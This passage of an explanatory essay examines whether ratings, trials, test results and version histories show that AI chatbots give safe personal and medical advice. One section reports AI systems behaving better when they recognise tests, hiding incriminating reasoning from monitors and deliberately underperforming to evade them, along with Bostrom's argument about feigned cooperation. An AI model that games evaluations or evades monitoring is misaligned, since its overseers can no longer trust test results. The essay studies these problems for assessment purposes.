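The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had happened. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent messages that Claude drafted, often to partners or relatives, and many quickly regretted it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." In another group of about the same size, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and appeared to have acted on them, for example by ending relationships, and most still believed the theories. Users' ratings reflected the harm only when users recognised it. Among the rated conversations, those with signs of regretted actions had a lower share of thumbs-up than average, but those with signs of false beliefs had a higher share.

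People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and the classifier makes mistakes, so these rates are approximate. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation in isolation. If a user followed Claude's advice and regretted it a month later, the researchers could not know unless she said so in the same conversation.

### Following people after the conversation

To learn whether advice helps, researchers have to go back to the people who received it. At least two randomised trials have done this for personal advice from general-purpose chatbots. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people in Britain. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had sought advice said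 they had followed it. Even among people who called their problem very severe, 62% said they had.

Their well-being ended up no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies. This is an average, so the advice could have helped some people and hurt others. "Following advice" was also a loose measure, since about 60% of the hobby group said they had followed advice too. And the participants had a safer adviser than the public did, because the researchers used a second model to block harmful answers. Without that filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful response.

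*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks, and the researchers recorded what they did about the advice. The researchers chose topics in which the person was considering something unwise or had already done it, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Over time, flattery made interaction with other people feel like more effort and less satisfying. A rating of the chatbot's answer would miss this effect because it appeared outside the chat.

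Neither trial lasted much longer than three weeks, and both relied on what people said about themselves. They are useful for finding out whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier within a month, but not whether a drug it recommended will damage their kidneys.

Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversation with invented characters. The researchers contacted them again about a year later, and only 439 replied. The study was about companionship, but a study of advice would face the same problem. Suppose 44 of the 439 (10%) had been badly harmed. The share among all 1,182 could then be anywhere from 4%, if none of the 743 who didn't reply had been badly harmed, to 67%, if all of them had. The researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people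 dropped out.

The results so far are mixed. A month-long study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), found that a chatbot designed to seek a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations, but the effect shrank over later sessions and brought no lasting benefit. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, students who used an AI system designed to support well-being became slightly less lonely than a comparison group and felt a stronger sense of belonging. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it was poorly justified, which suggests that users have some defence against bad arguments, though this doesn't protect them from bad advice that is argued well.

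### One failure of an unknown kind

A complete count of failures can still mislead if it leaves out what kind they were. For example, a monitor in a self-driving car might decide many times in each journey whether to intervene. It can fail by intervening for no reason or by missing a danger. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated what happens if the log records that the monitor failed but not in which way.

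Their assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor meets a target of about one failure in nine billion decisions, and wants to be 95% confident in a somewhat looser limit. As long as the monitor never fails, the missing detail makes no difference. Then it fails once, after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain her confidence, the assessor needs about 10 billion more correct decisions if she treats all failures alike, but about 10 trillion, or 1,000 times as many, if she takes the two kinds into account.

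This happens because a good monitor might be far better at avoiding one kind of failure than the other. For example, a monitor that met the target might give an occasional false alarm but almost never miss a danger. One missed danger would then be strong evidence that the monitor doesn't meet the target, while one false alarm would be weak evidence. An assessor who knows only that there was "a failure" can't tell which kind it was. If she also has no grounds for saying that a good monitor would fail in each way at least occasionally, the more detailed calculation never restores her confidence, however many correct decisions follow.

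These are worst-case figures, but the simpler calculation is also a worst-case method, so someone using it would think she was being careful. Salako and Muhammad suggest working out the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. A medical chatbot's records could have the same gap. A log of "wrong answers" might combine cases where it sent people to hospital needlessly with cases where it told people to stay at home during a heart attack.

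Their analysis assumes that the log contains every failure and that someone has judged each one correctly. Judging them is difficult. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, that doesn't show that braking was necessary, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

### Good behaviour while someone is watching

Another problem is that a system might behave differently when someone is recording the results. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI system with aims its makers would reject might understand that they would shut it down or retrain it if they found out. It would then have a reason to cooperate until it was too powerful for them to stop. A system with good aims would cooperate too, so its makers couldn't tell from its cooperation which kind they had.

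Bostrom describes how a track record could mislead people. In his scenario, early self-driving cars and other machines have accidents, and smarter versions have fewer. After many years, people conclude that smarter systems are safer. Their record is long, but all of it comes from systems too weak to gain anything by deceiving them.

Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has bad aims and would hide them whenever someone was watching. If such a system could always tell when it was being watched, it would pass every test, as would a system with good aims, so the assessor's estimate would still be 10% after a million tests.

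The record becomes informative again if the system makes mistakes. Suppose it mistakes one test in ten for real use, and misbehaves in one in 100 of those. It then misbehaves in about one test in 1,000, and has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row. If it passes them all, the assessor's estimate falls from 10% to about 0.5%. Such mistakes are the basis of a common objection to Bostrom, that AI systems will probably be bad at deception before they are good at it, and that people will catch the early attempts. But a system that waited for one particular opportunity, such as control of a bank's payments, could have a perfect record in everyday use as well as in tests.

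So it matters how well models recognise tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The figure for the human comparison group was 92%, and guessing would give 50%. Newer models may well do better.

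A model's results often change little when it recognises a test. If it identifies a set of sums as an exam, it will still try to get them right. Recognition is more of a concern in tests of honesty or restraint. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI systems for deception, found that models took fewer covert actions when they knew they were being evaluated. The same year, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then behaved worse in some tests, but the company concluded that recognition could not fully explain why it behaved better than earlier models. The evidence from these models suggests that good test results are somewhat inflated but not worthless.

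Fewer recorded failures can also mean that failures have become harder to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that some monitors read. If the monitoring had caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often.

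OpenAI believes that Astra really is better behaved, and cites other tests in which it was more likely to stay within its permitted limits. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it deliberately did badly on tests without them noticing. This shows that the model can evade the monitors, but not that it does so in ordinary use. Even so, an assessor can no longer treat a falling number of flags as evidence of better behaviour without checking how many failures the monitors miss, for example by planting known ones.

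A tradition has no motive to look good, so a manioc recipe doesn't remove more cyanide because an anthropologist is watching, although the cook might follow it more carefully. The people who keep a tradition can have strong motives to look good, since a diviner with a good reputation attracts more clients and can charge more. Clients know this. Hong and Henrich's *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination* describes sceptical clients among the Nuosu, a Yi people, and diviners who try to show that they are honest.

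AI companies have the same motive, and they hold most of the evidence. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that its makers designed to recognise an emissions test and turn the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Regulators learned this after outside researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads.

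## How much do AI systems change between and within versions?

Even a complete and honest count of outcomes is of limited use unless people know which system produced them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna to programmers and users of its desktop app in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). On October 7 it brought GPT-6 Luna to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The safety report for that release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), is subtitled "October 2026 update". OpenAI changed the model again on October 29 but kept the name. Someone who says in November that GPT-6 Luna has served her well since September may be describing three different models.

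### What can change an answer

Suppose the woman considering the thirty-year drug asks ChatGPT the same question about it today and next month. Her question may first pass through a *router*, a program that picks which model will answer. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has used one to move sensitive conversations to models that reason at greater length. The model can also depend on her subscription. Since October 29, Plus and Pro subscribers have got the updated GPT-6 Luna only after using up their allowance of messages with GPT-6 (Infobae, 2026), so on either plan she could start a conversation with one model and finish it with another.

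The company also puts its own standing instructions before her question and can rewrite them overnight, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became too flattering. Such additions may matter a lot. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API, the connection programmers use, with 14 conversations in each. In its documentation, OpenAI presents the API model as a way to evaluate what ChatGPT users get. But flattery, harmful advice and similar behaviour were nearly twice as intense through the API, and GPT-4o referred people to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. The researchers couldn't see what caused the gap, but extra instructions and filters in ChatGPT are a likely explanation.

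Retraining changes a model's weights and can alter its behavior on subjects unrelated to the training. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. Its answers to unrelated questions then included the claim that AI should enslave humanity.

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much. Less reasoning can produce a different answer from the same weights. Using a tool can also change the answer. If the system searches the web before answering the woman's question, it may find a new study next month, or the search may fail and the system may answer without one.

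Finally, a model's answers can change even if its weights don't, because of the *serving layer*, the software and settings between the stored model and the user. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on which other users' requests the computer is processing at the same time. If two possible next words are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word.

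### Updates and ordinary variation

An *announced update* is a change that the provider tells users about, and a *silent update* is one that it doesn't. A model's name doesn't reliably show that either has happened. OpenAI described the October 29 change to GPT-6 Luna in its release notes, but anyone who didn't read them saw the same name as before. One name can also cover two versions at once. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna for ChatGPT in August 2026, it kept using the July versions in its products for programming and office work. In its safety report, OpenAI used the month to distinguish the two versions of each model.

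Programmers can often ask for a *pinned version*, a dated model name that the provider promises to keep pointing at the same model. The provider can point an alias, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, at a new model at any time. A pinned version fixes the weights, but the serving layer may still change, and people who use a chatbot through its website usually can't pin a version.

*Behavioural drift* is a measured change over time in how a system answers the same questions, beyond its ordinary variation. That variation can be large. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) gave two small models the same requests up to 30 times each. A model's *temperature* controls how randomly it picks its next word, and at zero it should always pick the most probable one. Even at zero, the number of different wordings was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9%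 for a Llama model, or about seven and three wordings per request over 30 runs. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new wording.

Nicholson compared the exact wording of answers, so two that differed by a comma counted as different even if they gave the same advice. Her figures therefore don't show how often an unchanged model switches from a right answer to a wrong one, but they do show that two different answers a month apart are no evidence of an update.

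### The same average with different answers

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 medical questions with agreed answers, and puts them to its AI system before and after an update.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 840 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

Suppose the old and new versions of a system each answer 900 questions correctly on the same test, but the new version misses 60 that the old one got right and gains 60 that the old one missed. Comparing the averages would not reveal the change. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each of these losses a *negative flip*. They measure the rate of negative flips as a share of the questions that the old version answered correctly, which here is 60 out of 900, or 6.7%. If the 60 losses are about drug interactions and the 60 gains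 are about diet, the update has made the system more dangerous without changing its accuracy.

Another measure is the share of all requests whose outcome differs between the two versions. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend checking it at every update. If the only outcomes are right and wrong, the share is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. Half of those changes are improvements, so a high figure is a reason to read the answers but doesn't by itself show that the update made the system worse. Abbas and colleagues have in mind broader outcomes, such as whether the system answers, declines or passes the case to a person. They acknowledge that this misses changes within an outcome, as when a chatbot that used to recommend one tablet now recommends ten, because both responses count as answers.

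Some of the 120 changes would have happened without an update. To estimate how many, the clinic can ask the old version its questions twice. Kaplan calls this a *null test*, because the true difference between two samples from the same model is zero. If 50 answers switch between right and wrong across the two runs, and the new version is about as variable as the old one, the update caused roughly 70 of the 120 changes.

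Kaplan tried the method on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including copies that he had trained further. One test had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would turn down resources or powers that its task didn't require. He ran it twice on each of 40 setups, and the score typically changed by about 3 percentage points between runs. In two of the 40 setups, the difference looked statistically significant at the 5% level, which is the number expected from chance alone. If a study used a test of this size and found a two-point decline after an update, the decline might therefore be due to chance.

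When a test finds no drift, people need to know how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan uses the same formula as for the sprained ankles to report the smallest change his test would detect 80% of the time. That change was about 3 points for Qwen with its reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions, so detecting one extra bad answer in 1,000 would take about 27,000 questions, each in six wordings.

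He also found that scores for the unmodified Qwen differed by up to about 3 points from one server to another. Someone who tests a commercial system in March and again in June may get different servers, and has no easy way to tell.

### The prime number test

The most famous study of drift is best known for a result that other researchers soon reinterpreted. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. When they asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The drop seemed to prove what many users had been complaining about, that ChatGPT was getting worse.

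The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a system that always answered yes would get full marks and one that always answered no would get none. After testing numbers that weren't prime, they concluded that the March version mostly answered yes and the June version mostly no, whether or not the number was prime. The study also reported that far less of GPT-4's code ran without edits in June than in March. Narayanan and Kapoor explained that the newer version had started adding formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as errors without checking whether the code itself was correct.

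They argued that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. A model can keep an ability but need a different prompt to show it. They accepted that such a change can still be a serious problem for anyone who built a product around the old behaviour. The same is true for the woman asking about her drug, because she gets the answer the system gives to her wording, even if better wording would have produced a better answer.

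Part of the decline remained after the correction. In the version of the study that Chen and his colleagues published in 2024, half of the numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what always answering "no" would score. They attributed some of the fall to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. They also ran something close to a null test, in which the same version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, according to Kaplan, so ordinary variation can't explain a drop of 33 points.

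Yes-or-no tests still have this weakness. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten recent models 20 moral dilemmas in many equivalent forms, for 1.35 million trials in total. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever option was listed last, regardless of which course of action that meant. If an update changed only these biases, a test with a single wording could falsely suggest that the model's moral judgement had changed. Huang avoids this by varying the wording and the order separately, and treats the test date as part of what is being measured.

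### GPT-5 between August and October 2025

Kirgis and colleagues found a change in GPT-5's behaviour that was too large to be a quirk of wording. In their tests, another AI model plays a user drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories and talks to GPT-5 for 20 turns. A grader scores each of GPT-5's replies for bad behaviour, such as reinforcing the delusion, and good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. In mid-August 2025, bad behaviour scored about ten times as high as good behaviour. In early October, with the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name, the ratio was roughly reversed.

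The August data came from SpiralBench, another team's project, whose creator, Sam Paech, joined the later study as a co-author. Both teams also tested GPT-4o through the API and got about the same results, so differences in their methods are less likely to explain the apparent drift. The same dated version of GPT-5 graded the conversations from both months, so the standard stayed the same. Fourteen conversations are too few to measure a small change, but a reversal this large can be detected without much precision.

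They tested gpt-5-chat-latest, which is an alias, so OpenAI had never promised that the model behind it would stay the same. On October 3, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The update probably explains much of the reversal, given the timing and the subject. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published 24 days after the update, compares the two versions.

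| OpenAI's test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies to signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Acceptable replies to unhealthy emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Acceptable replies to users who intend self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Acceptable replies about extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Short factual questions answered correctly | 46% | 44% |
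| Short factual questions answered wrongly | 49% | 52% |

Scores rose in 12 of the 13 categories of unacceptable content, and very sharply on mental health. OpenAI says it built these tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, so the low August scores partly reflect how it chose the cases. A test made up largely of cases the old version failed also can't detect many cases where the new version does worse.

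The roughly 4,000 factual questions were not chosen that way, and the new version did slightly worse on them. Luck could just about explain the fall in correct answers, but probably not the rise in wrong ones. The new version gave about 80 fewer correct answers overall, so there must have been at least that many negative flips, and there could have been several times as many. A user who asked ChatGPT about both her panic attacks and the date of a battle might have found it much better on the first and a little worse on the second.

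### A dated name that seemed to change

Drift under a pinned version would be more troubling, because users pin a version to avoid drift. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports such a case with the version of GPT-4o dated August 6, 2024. In the experiment, GPT-4o judged another model's answers. That model answered tasks using one of 11 strategies, such as working step by step, and used a strategy more often after GPT-4o preferred an answer produced with it. Liu measured how much the strategies learned on text tasks changed what the model later learned on visual ones. A score of zero meant no effect, and anything above 0.5 meant a substantial effect.

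In May 2026, eight runs averaged 1.18. In June, eight runs of the same procedure all gave exactly zero. Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, and argues that eight runs in each group are enough because the difference is so large. A difference that large makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out causes other than an update.

Liu reached GPT-4o through a proxy, a third-party service that forwards requests to OpenAI. The proxy could have switched models or failed without OpenAI changing anything. On June 27, Liu repeated the experiment with the same dated version through a different service, and the effect returned, at about 1.0 to 1.25. If OpenAI had changed the model behind the name, the change should have shown up through the second service too, unless OpenAI had reversed it by then. Eight results of exactly zero also look more like a fault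 in the experiment than a change in a judge's preferences, and Liu discards another set of zeros from GPT-4o as an artifact.

The case is therefore weak evidence that providers change pinned versions, but better evidence that a user who goes through an intermediary can't tell which part of the chain has changed. Many people use AI systems this way, through an app that their bank or hospital has bought from another company.

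### Essay markers and broken answers

A newly named model can be expected to behave differently from its predecessor, but the difference may be larger than people expect if they think of an upgrade as a better copy of the same thing. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used 12 models to mark 2,377 school essays in Portuguese and English. He registered his hypotheses and methods before collecting data, so he could not choose an analysis to suit the results. Five comparisons were between an older and a newer model from the same company, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5.

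In all five pairs, the two versions differed in how harshly they marked. The largest difference was 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A school that upgraded its AI marker between two equally good classes could conclude that the second class was 133 points worse. Sunkavalli predicted that harshness would change while agreement with human markers stayed the same, so the usual check of agreement would miss the change. This prediction failed because agreement also changed in four of the five comparisons.

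Sunkavalli also tested a safeguard in which the school gives both versions the same 20 essays and compares the marks. This caught four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. He accessed every model through a single Amazon service, so his results may also reflect changes in how Amazon ran the models. One model's provider withdrew it partway through the study, and it returned no marks for the 12 essays he was using to check that the markers hadn't changed.

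A shift in severity affects every essay in roughly the same direction, so a school can correct for much of it by adding points. Negative flips are harder to correct because they affect scattered answers. Sheng and Lu studied them in open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. After one upgrade, Qwen changed its answer for the loudest animal on Earth from the blue whale, which the test counted as correct, to the howler monkey. In another question, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who each pay $15. The old version correctly calculated her weekly earnings as $7,425. The new one gave $2,925, which is what she would earn from Saturday and a single weekday.

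On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, which is at least 8%. These were real releases that their makers presented as improvements. The models were small and the researchers turned off any explicit reasoning, so the figure may be lower for the best commercial systems.

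Sheng and Lu wanted to predict which answers the upgrade would break, so that an operator could send risky questions to a person or back to the old model. The new model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer, worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, adding a measure of how far the upgrade had shifted the probabilities of the words in an answer helped more often. No signal was best for every task or every upgrade, and combining several rarely improved on the best one. The broken answers also weren't simply those to the questions that were hardest for the old model.

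These signals could give some warning to a hospital that runs an open model. A patient using ChatGPT can't use them because they depend on internal probabilities that commercial providers don't expose, and most of the better signals also require access to both versions of the model.

### Drift that reasoning hides

A system can also change without its answers changing, as long as it reasons before answering. Kaplan further trained copies of Qwen on 6,000 medical questions and answers. For some copies, all the answers were correct, while for others a share of them were subtly harmful. He then asked the copies 240 new medical questions, with reasoning on and off.

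| Harmful share of training answers | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 7% | 54% |

Testing the 75% copy only with its reasoning on would have made it look almost harmless, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave harmful advice to two patients in five. The true rates are probably higher, because the program that marked the answers caught only 77% of a sample of known harmful answers. The 75% copy's tendency to seek unneeded resources or powers also barely changed with reasoning on, but with reasoning off, the share of acceptable answers fell by 30 percentage points.

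A few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change. Meaningless filler in place of the reasoning also seemed to hide some of it, perhaps half as much, so the content of the reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Kaplan found the reasoning about as well behaved as the answers, so it didn't contain harmful plans that the answers left out.

He caused this drift deliberately, in a small model, with training data that no responsible company would use. Nobody has shown that ordinary updates to commercial models cause hidden changes like this. But the result supports OpenAI's approach to its August 2026 models. OpenAI ran all its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users because most use happens there. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

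Changes to reasoning settings matter more than they seem to. In April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become less thorough. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Quietly Reduced Thinking Power Without User Notice* (2026), posts on X claimed that Anthropic had lowered the default effort from high to medium without telling users and had hidden the reasoning from their session logs. One post said that a director at the chipmaker AMD had records of 7,000 sessions that proved the decline. Others guessed that Anthropic was short of computing power.

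The article relies on these posts, so it is poor evidence of what Anthropic did or why. Records from 7,000 sessions are much better evidence than an impression, but a programmer's tasks also change from month to month, so a fixed set of tasks would have been more convincing. If the claim about the default is right, though, users could have gotten worse work without any change to the model's weights. The system would have changed for users who had never opened the settings, but those who had explicitly chosen high effort might not have noticed anything.

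### Three weeks of GPT-6 Luna

The October 29 update to GPT-6 Luna is unusually well documented, because OpenAI published results unfavourable to the new version. The company wanted the update to make answers shorter, with less flattery. Infobae reports the scores, out of 100, from OpenAI's tests on health questions.

| Test | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
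| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

All five scores fell. The average answer also became about 12% shorter, from 3,361 characters to 2,970, which leaves less room for useful advice. But the first score already corrects for length, so shorter answers alone may not explain the decline. OpenAI gives a standard error of about one point for the new version's mental health score. If the old version's standard error is similar, the three-point fall in that score is slightly more than chance would usually produce. The drop of 0.8 on the professional test is small enough that it might be due to chance.

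The new version also made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. Free ChatGPT was therefore more accurate in November than in August, but less accurate than in the middle of October. OpenAI shows the error rates only in a chart, without stating the figures, so outsiders can see the order of the three versions more easily than the size of the differences.

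If the update removed a lot of flattery, users could be better off despite a few more errors. But OpenAI's announcement included no sample conversations or comparative results to show how much it removed, as the technology site Mixed noted. The update went to people on the free and Go plans and to those who use ChatGPT without signing in, and none of them could choose to keep the October 7 version.

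## Does a record carry over when the system is changed?

Free users of ChatGPT lost the October 7 version of GPT-6 Luna after three weeks. A hospital that had spent those weeks checking the model's answers about medicines would now have a good record for a version that most of its patients can no longer use. The record may still be useful, because the new version is probably similar to the old one, but how useful depends on how sure anyone can be that the update did not make the model worse.

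### Whose record is it?

Suppose the woman considering the thirty-year drug learns that researchers have checked many AI answers about medicines. The figures below are made up.

| Whose answers | Answers checked | Wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version she is using | 300 | 0 | Below 1 in 100, with 95% confidence |
| All versions sold under the same name | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 5,000 |
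| All the developer's models | 200,000 | 400 | 1 in 500 |
| Language models in general | 2 million | 20,000 | 1 in 100 |

Her answer came from a system that fits all four descriptions, but the measured failure rate is 50 times higher for language models in general than for systems with that product name. The record of the version she used is the most relevant but also the shortest.

Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Reliabilists hold that whether a belief has good grounds depends on the process that produced it, but the same process can be described in many ways. In 1998, Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists had no acceptable way to choose among these descriptions. A description can be so narrow that it fits only one event, such as this model answering this question this morning. That process is perfectly reliable if the answer is right, so a patient would already have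 to know the answer was right to know the process was reliable. A description can also be so broad that it groups careful answers with careless ones.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a principle, so that nobody can pick a description case by case to suit the verdict they favour. Its verdicts must be plausible, and it must not rely on the idea of good grounds, which reliabilism is supposed to explain. The first condition matters most for AI, because a developer with a new model would like to cite its own reputation, while a developer whose older models did badly would like people to judge only the latest one.

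Juan Comesaña's solution is to describe the process by what a person believes and the evidence she bases it on. The woman believes the drug is right for her because a product with a certain name recommended it. If the name is all she knows, the relevant process seems to include every version that has used the name. *Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem* instead looks at how a person arrives at her degree of confidence, and applies this idea to Brian Weatherson's puzzle about the period over which to measure a process's reliability. Updates raise the same puzzle, since a product that was reliable until October and unreliable afterwards might look reliable over the whole year.

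Michael Bishop replied to Conee and Feldman that every theory of justified belief has to solve the generality problem, so the problem can't count against reliabilism in particular. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disagreed, arguing that a theory based on a person's evidence can handle Bishop's examples without solving it. Tolly, in *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem*, sides with Bishop and Comesaña. The dispute remains open, according to PhilArchive's summary of the topic. *Complexly Based Beliefs* argues that for some important beliefs no proposed solution can succeed.

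Bishop has a point in practice, because whatever theory of knowledge the woman accepts, she has to decide which record to go by. But she can use more than one row of the table. She can treat the record of older versions as evidence about the current one, and discount it for the possibility that something important has changed. Engineers who replace safety software have tried to calculate how large that discount should be.

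### One per cent of doubt

A nuclear power station may replace its emergency shutdown software with a new program that does the same job in the same plant. The old program has a long record and the new one has none, but the engineers have reasons to think the new one is better. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues worked out how far the old record supports the new program in such a case.

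They start with what can be called *no-worse confidence*, the probability an assessor gives to the new version being at least as reliable as the old one. Let this be *c*, and suppose she knows that the old version fails on a share *p* of demands. If the new version is no worse, its failure rate is at most *p*. If it is worse, she has said nothing about how much worse, so it could fail every time. Averaging the two gives the highest failure rate she could expect:

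*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × 1 = 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

For example, if the old version fails once in 10,000 answers and she is 99% sure that the new one is no worse, the result is 0.0101, or about 100 times the old failure rate. Nearly all of that comes from her 1% of doubt. Even if the old version could never fail, the result would still be 1 in 100. To keep the result within twice the old rate, she would have to be 99.99% sure about the update.

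No real update is likely to produce a chatbot that gets every answer wrong, and if one did, people would notice within minutes. The worst case is so severe because "no worse" only ranks the two versions, without limiting how much worse the new one could be if that ranking is wrong. An assessor who could rule out very bad versions on other grounds would get a much lower figure.

Testing the new version is one way to rule them out. The table applies the same method to this example after a number of tests without a failure.

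| Clean tests of the new version | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 99 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 100 | 1 in 7,300 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 9,600 |

Ten tests make such a difference because a version that always fails can't pass even one. After ten clean tests, the most damaging possibility left is a version that fails about once in 11 answers. Such a version would pass ten tests in a row only 38% of the time, and the assessor thought there was only a 1% chance the new version was worse at all.

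The figure in this example never falls below 1 in 10,000, however many more tests the new version passes. The assessor has said that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, so it could still be exactly as bad. Littlewood and colleagues show that she can reach a lower figure if she has grounds to say how likely the old system was to be much better than required, or even free of faults. Having such grounds may be realistic for a simple shutdown program but not for a chatbot.

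In practice, the assessor won't know the old system's exact failure rate either. In one of the paper's examples, she is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its worst-case expected failure rate is 11%. Ten tests without a failure reduce it to about 1 in 200, and 1,000 reduce it to just above 1 in 1,000.

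This helps when answers can be checked soon. A hospital could test a new version in an afternoon on 100 questions with known answers, as long as those questions resemble the ones its patients ask. But for the thirty-year drug, a test is clean only if a person takes the advice and stays well for thirty years. The version will be out of use before any such test finishes, so the worst case stays at about 1 in 100.

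### Why the old record is not a cautious starting point

An assessor may be certain that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues show that she would still be too optimistic if she skipped these calculations, applied everything she believes about the old version's failure rate to the new version, and updated it as the test results came in. This shortcut seems cautious because it gives the new version no credit for being better.

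Suppose she thinks the old version is equally likely to fail once in 100 answers or once in 10,000. She assumes the same about the new version, which then passes 300 tests. A version that fails once in 100 answers would pass all 300 only 5% of the time, so she almost rules out that failure rate. Her expected failure rate for the new version falls to about 1 in 1,700.

But the new version could be somewhat better than a bad old one. If the old version failed once in 100 answers, the new one might fail once in 230. It would then pass 300 tests 27% of the time, so it is a bigger problem for her reasoning than an unimproved version, which the tests would be much more likely to catch. And if the old version failed only once in 10,000 answers, the new one might be no better than that. When she includes these possibilities, the expected failure rate after the 300 tests is about 1 in 970, nearly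 twice what she calculated.

### Where could the 99% come from?

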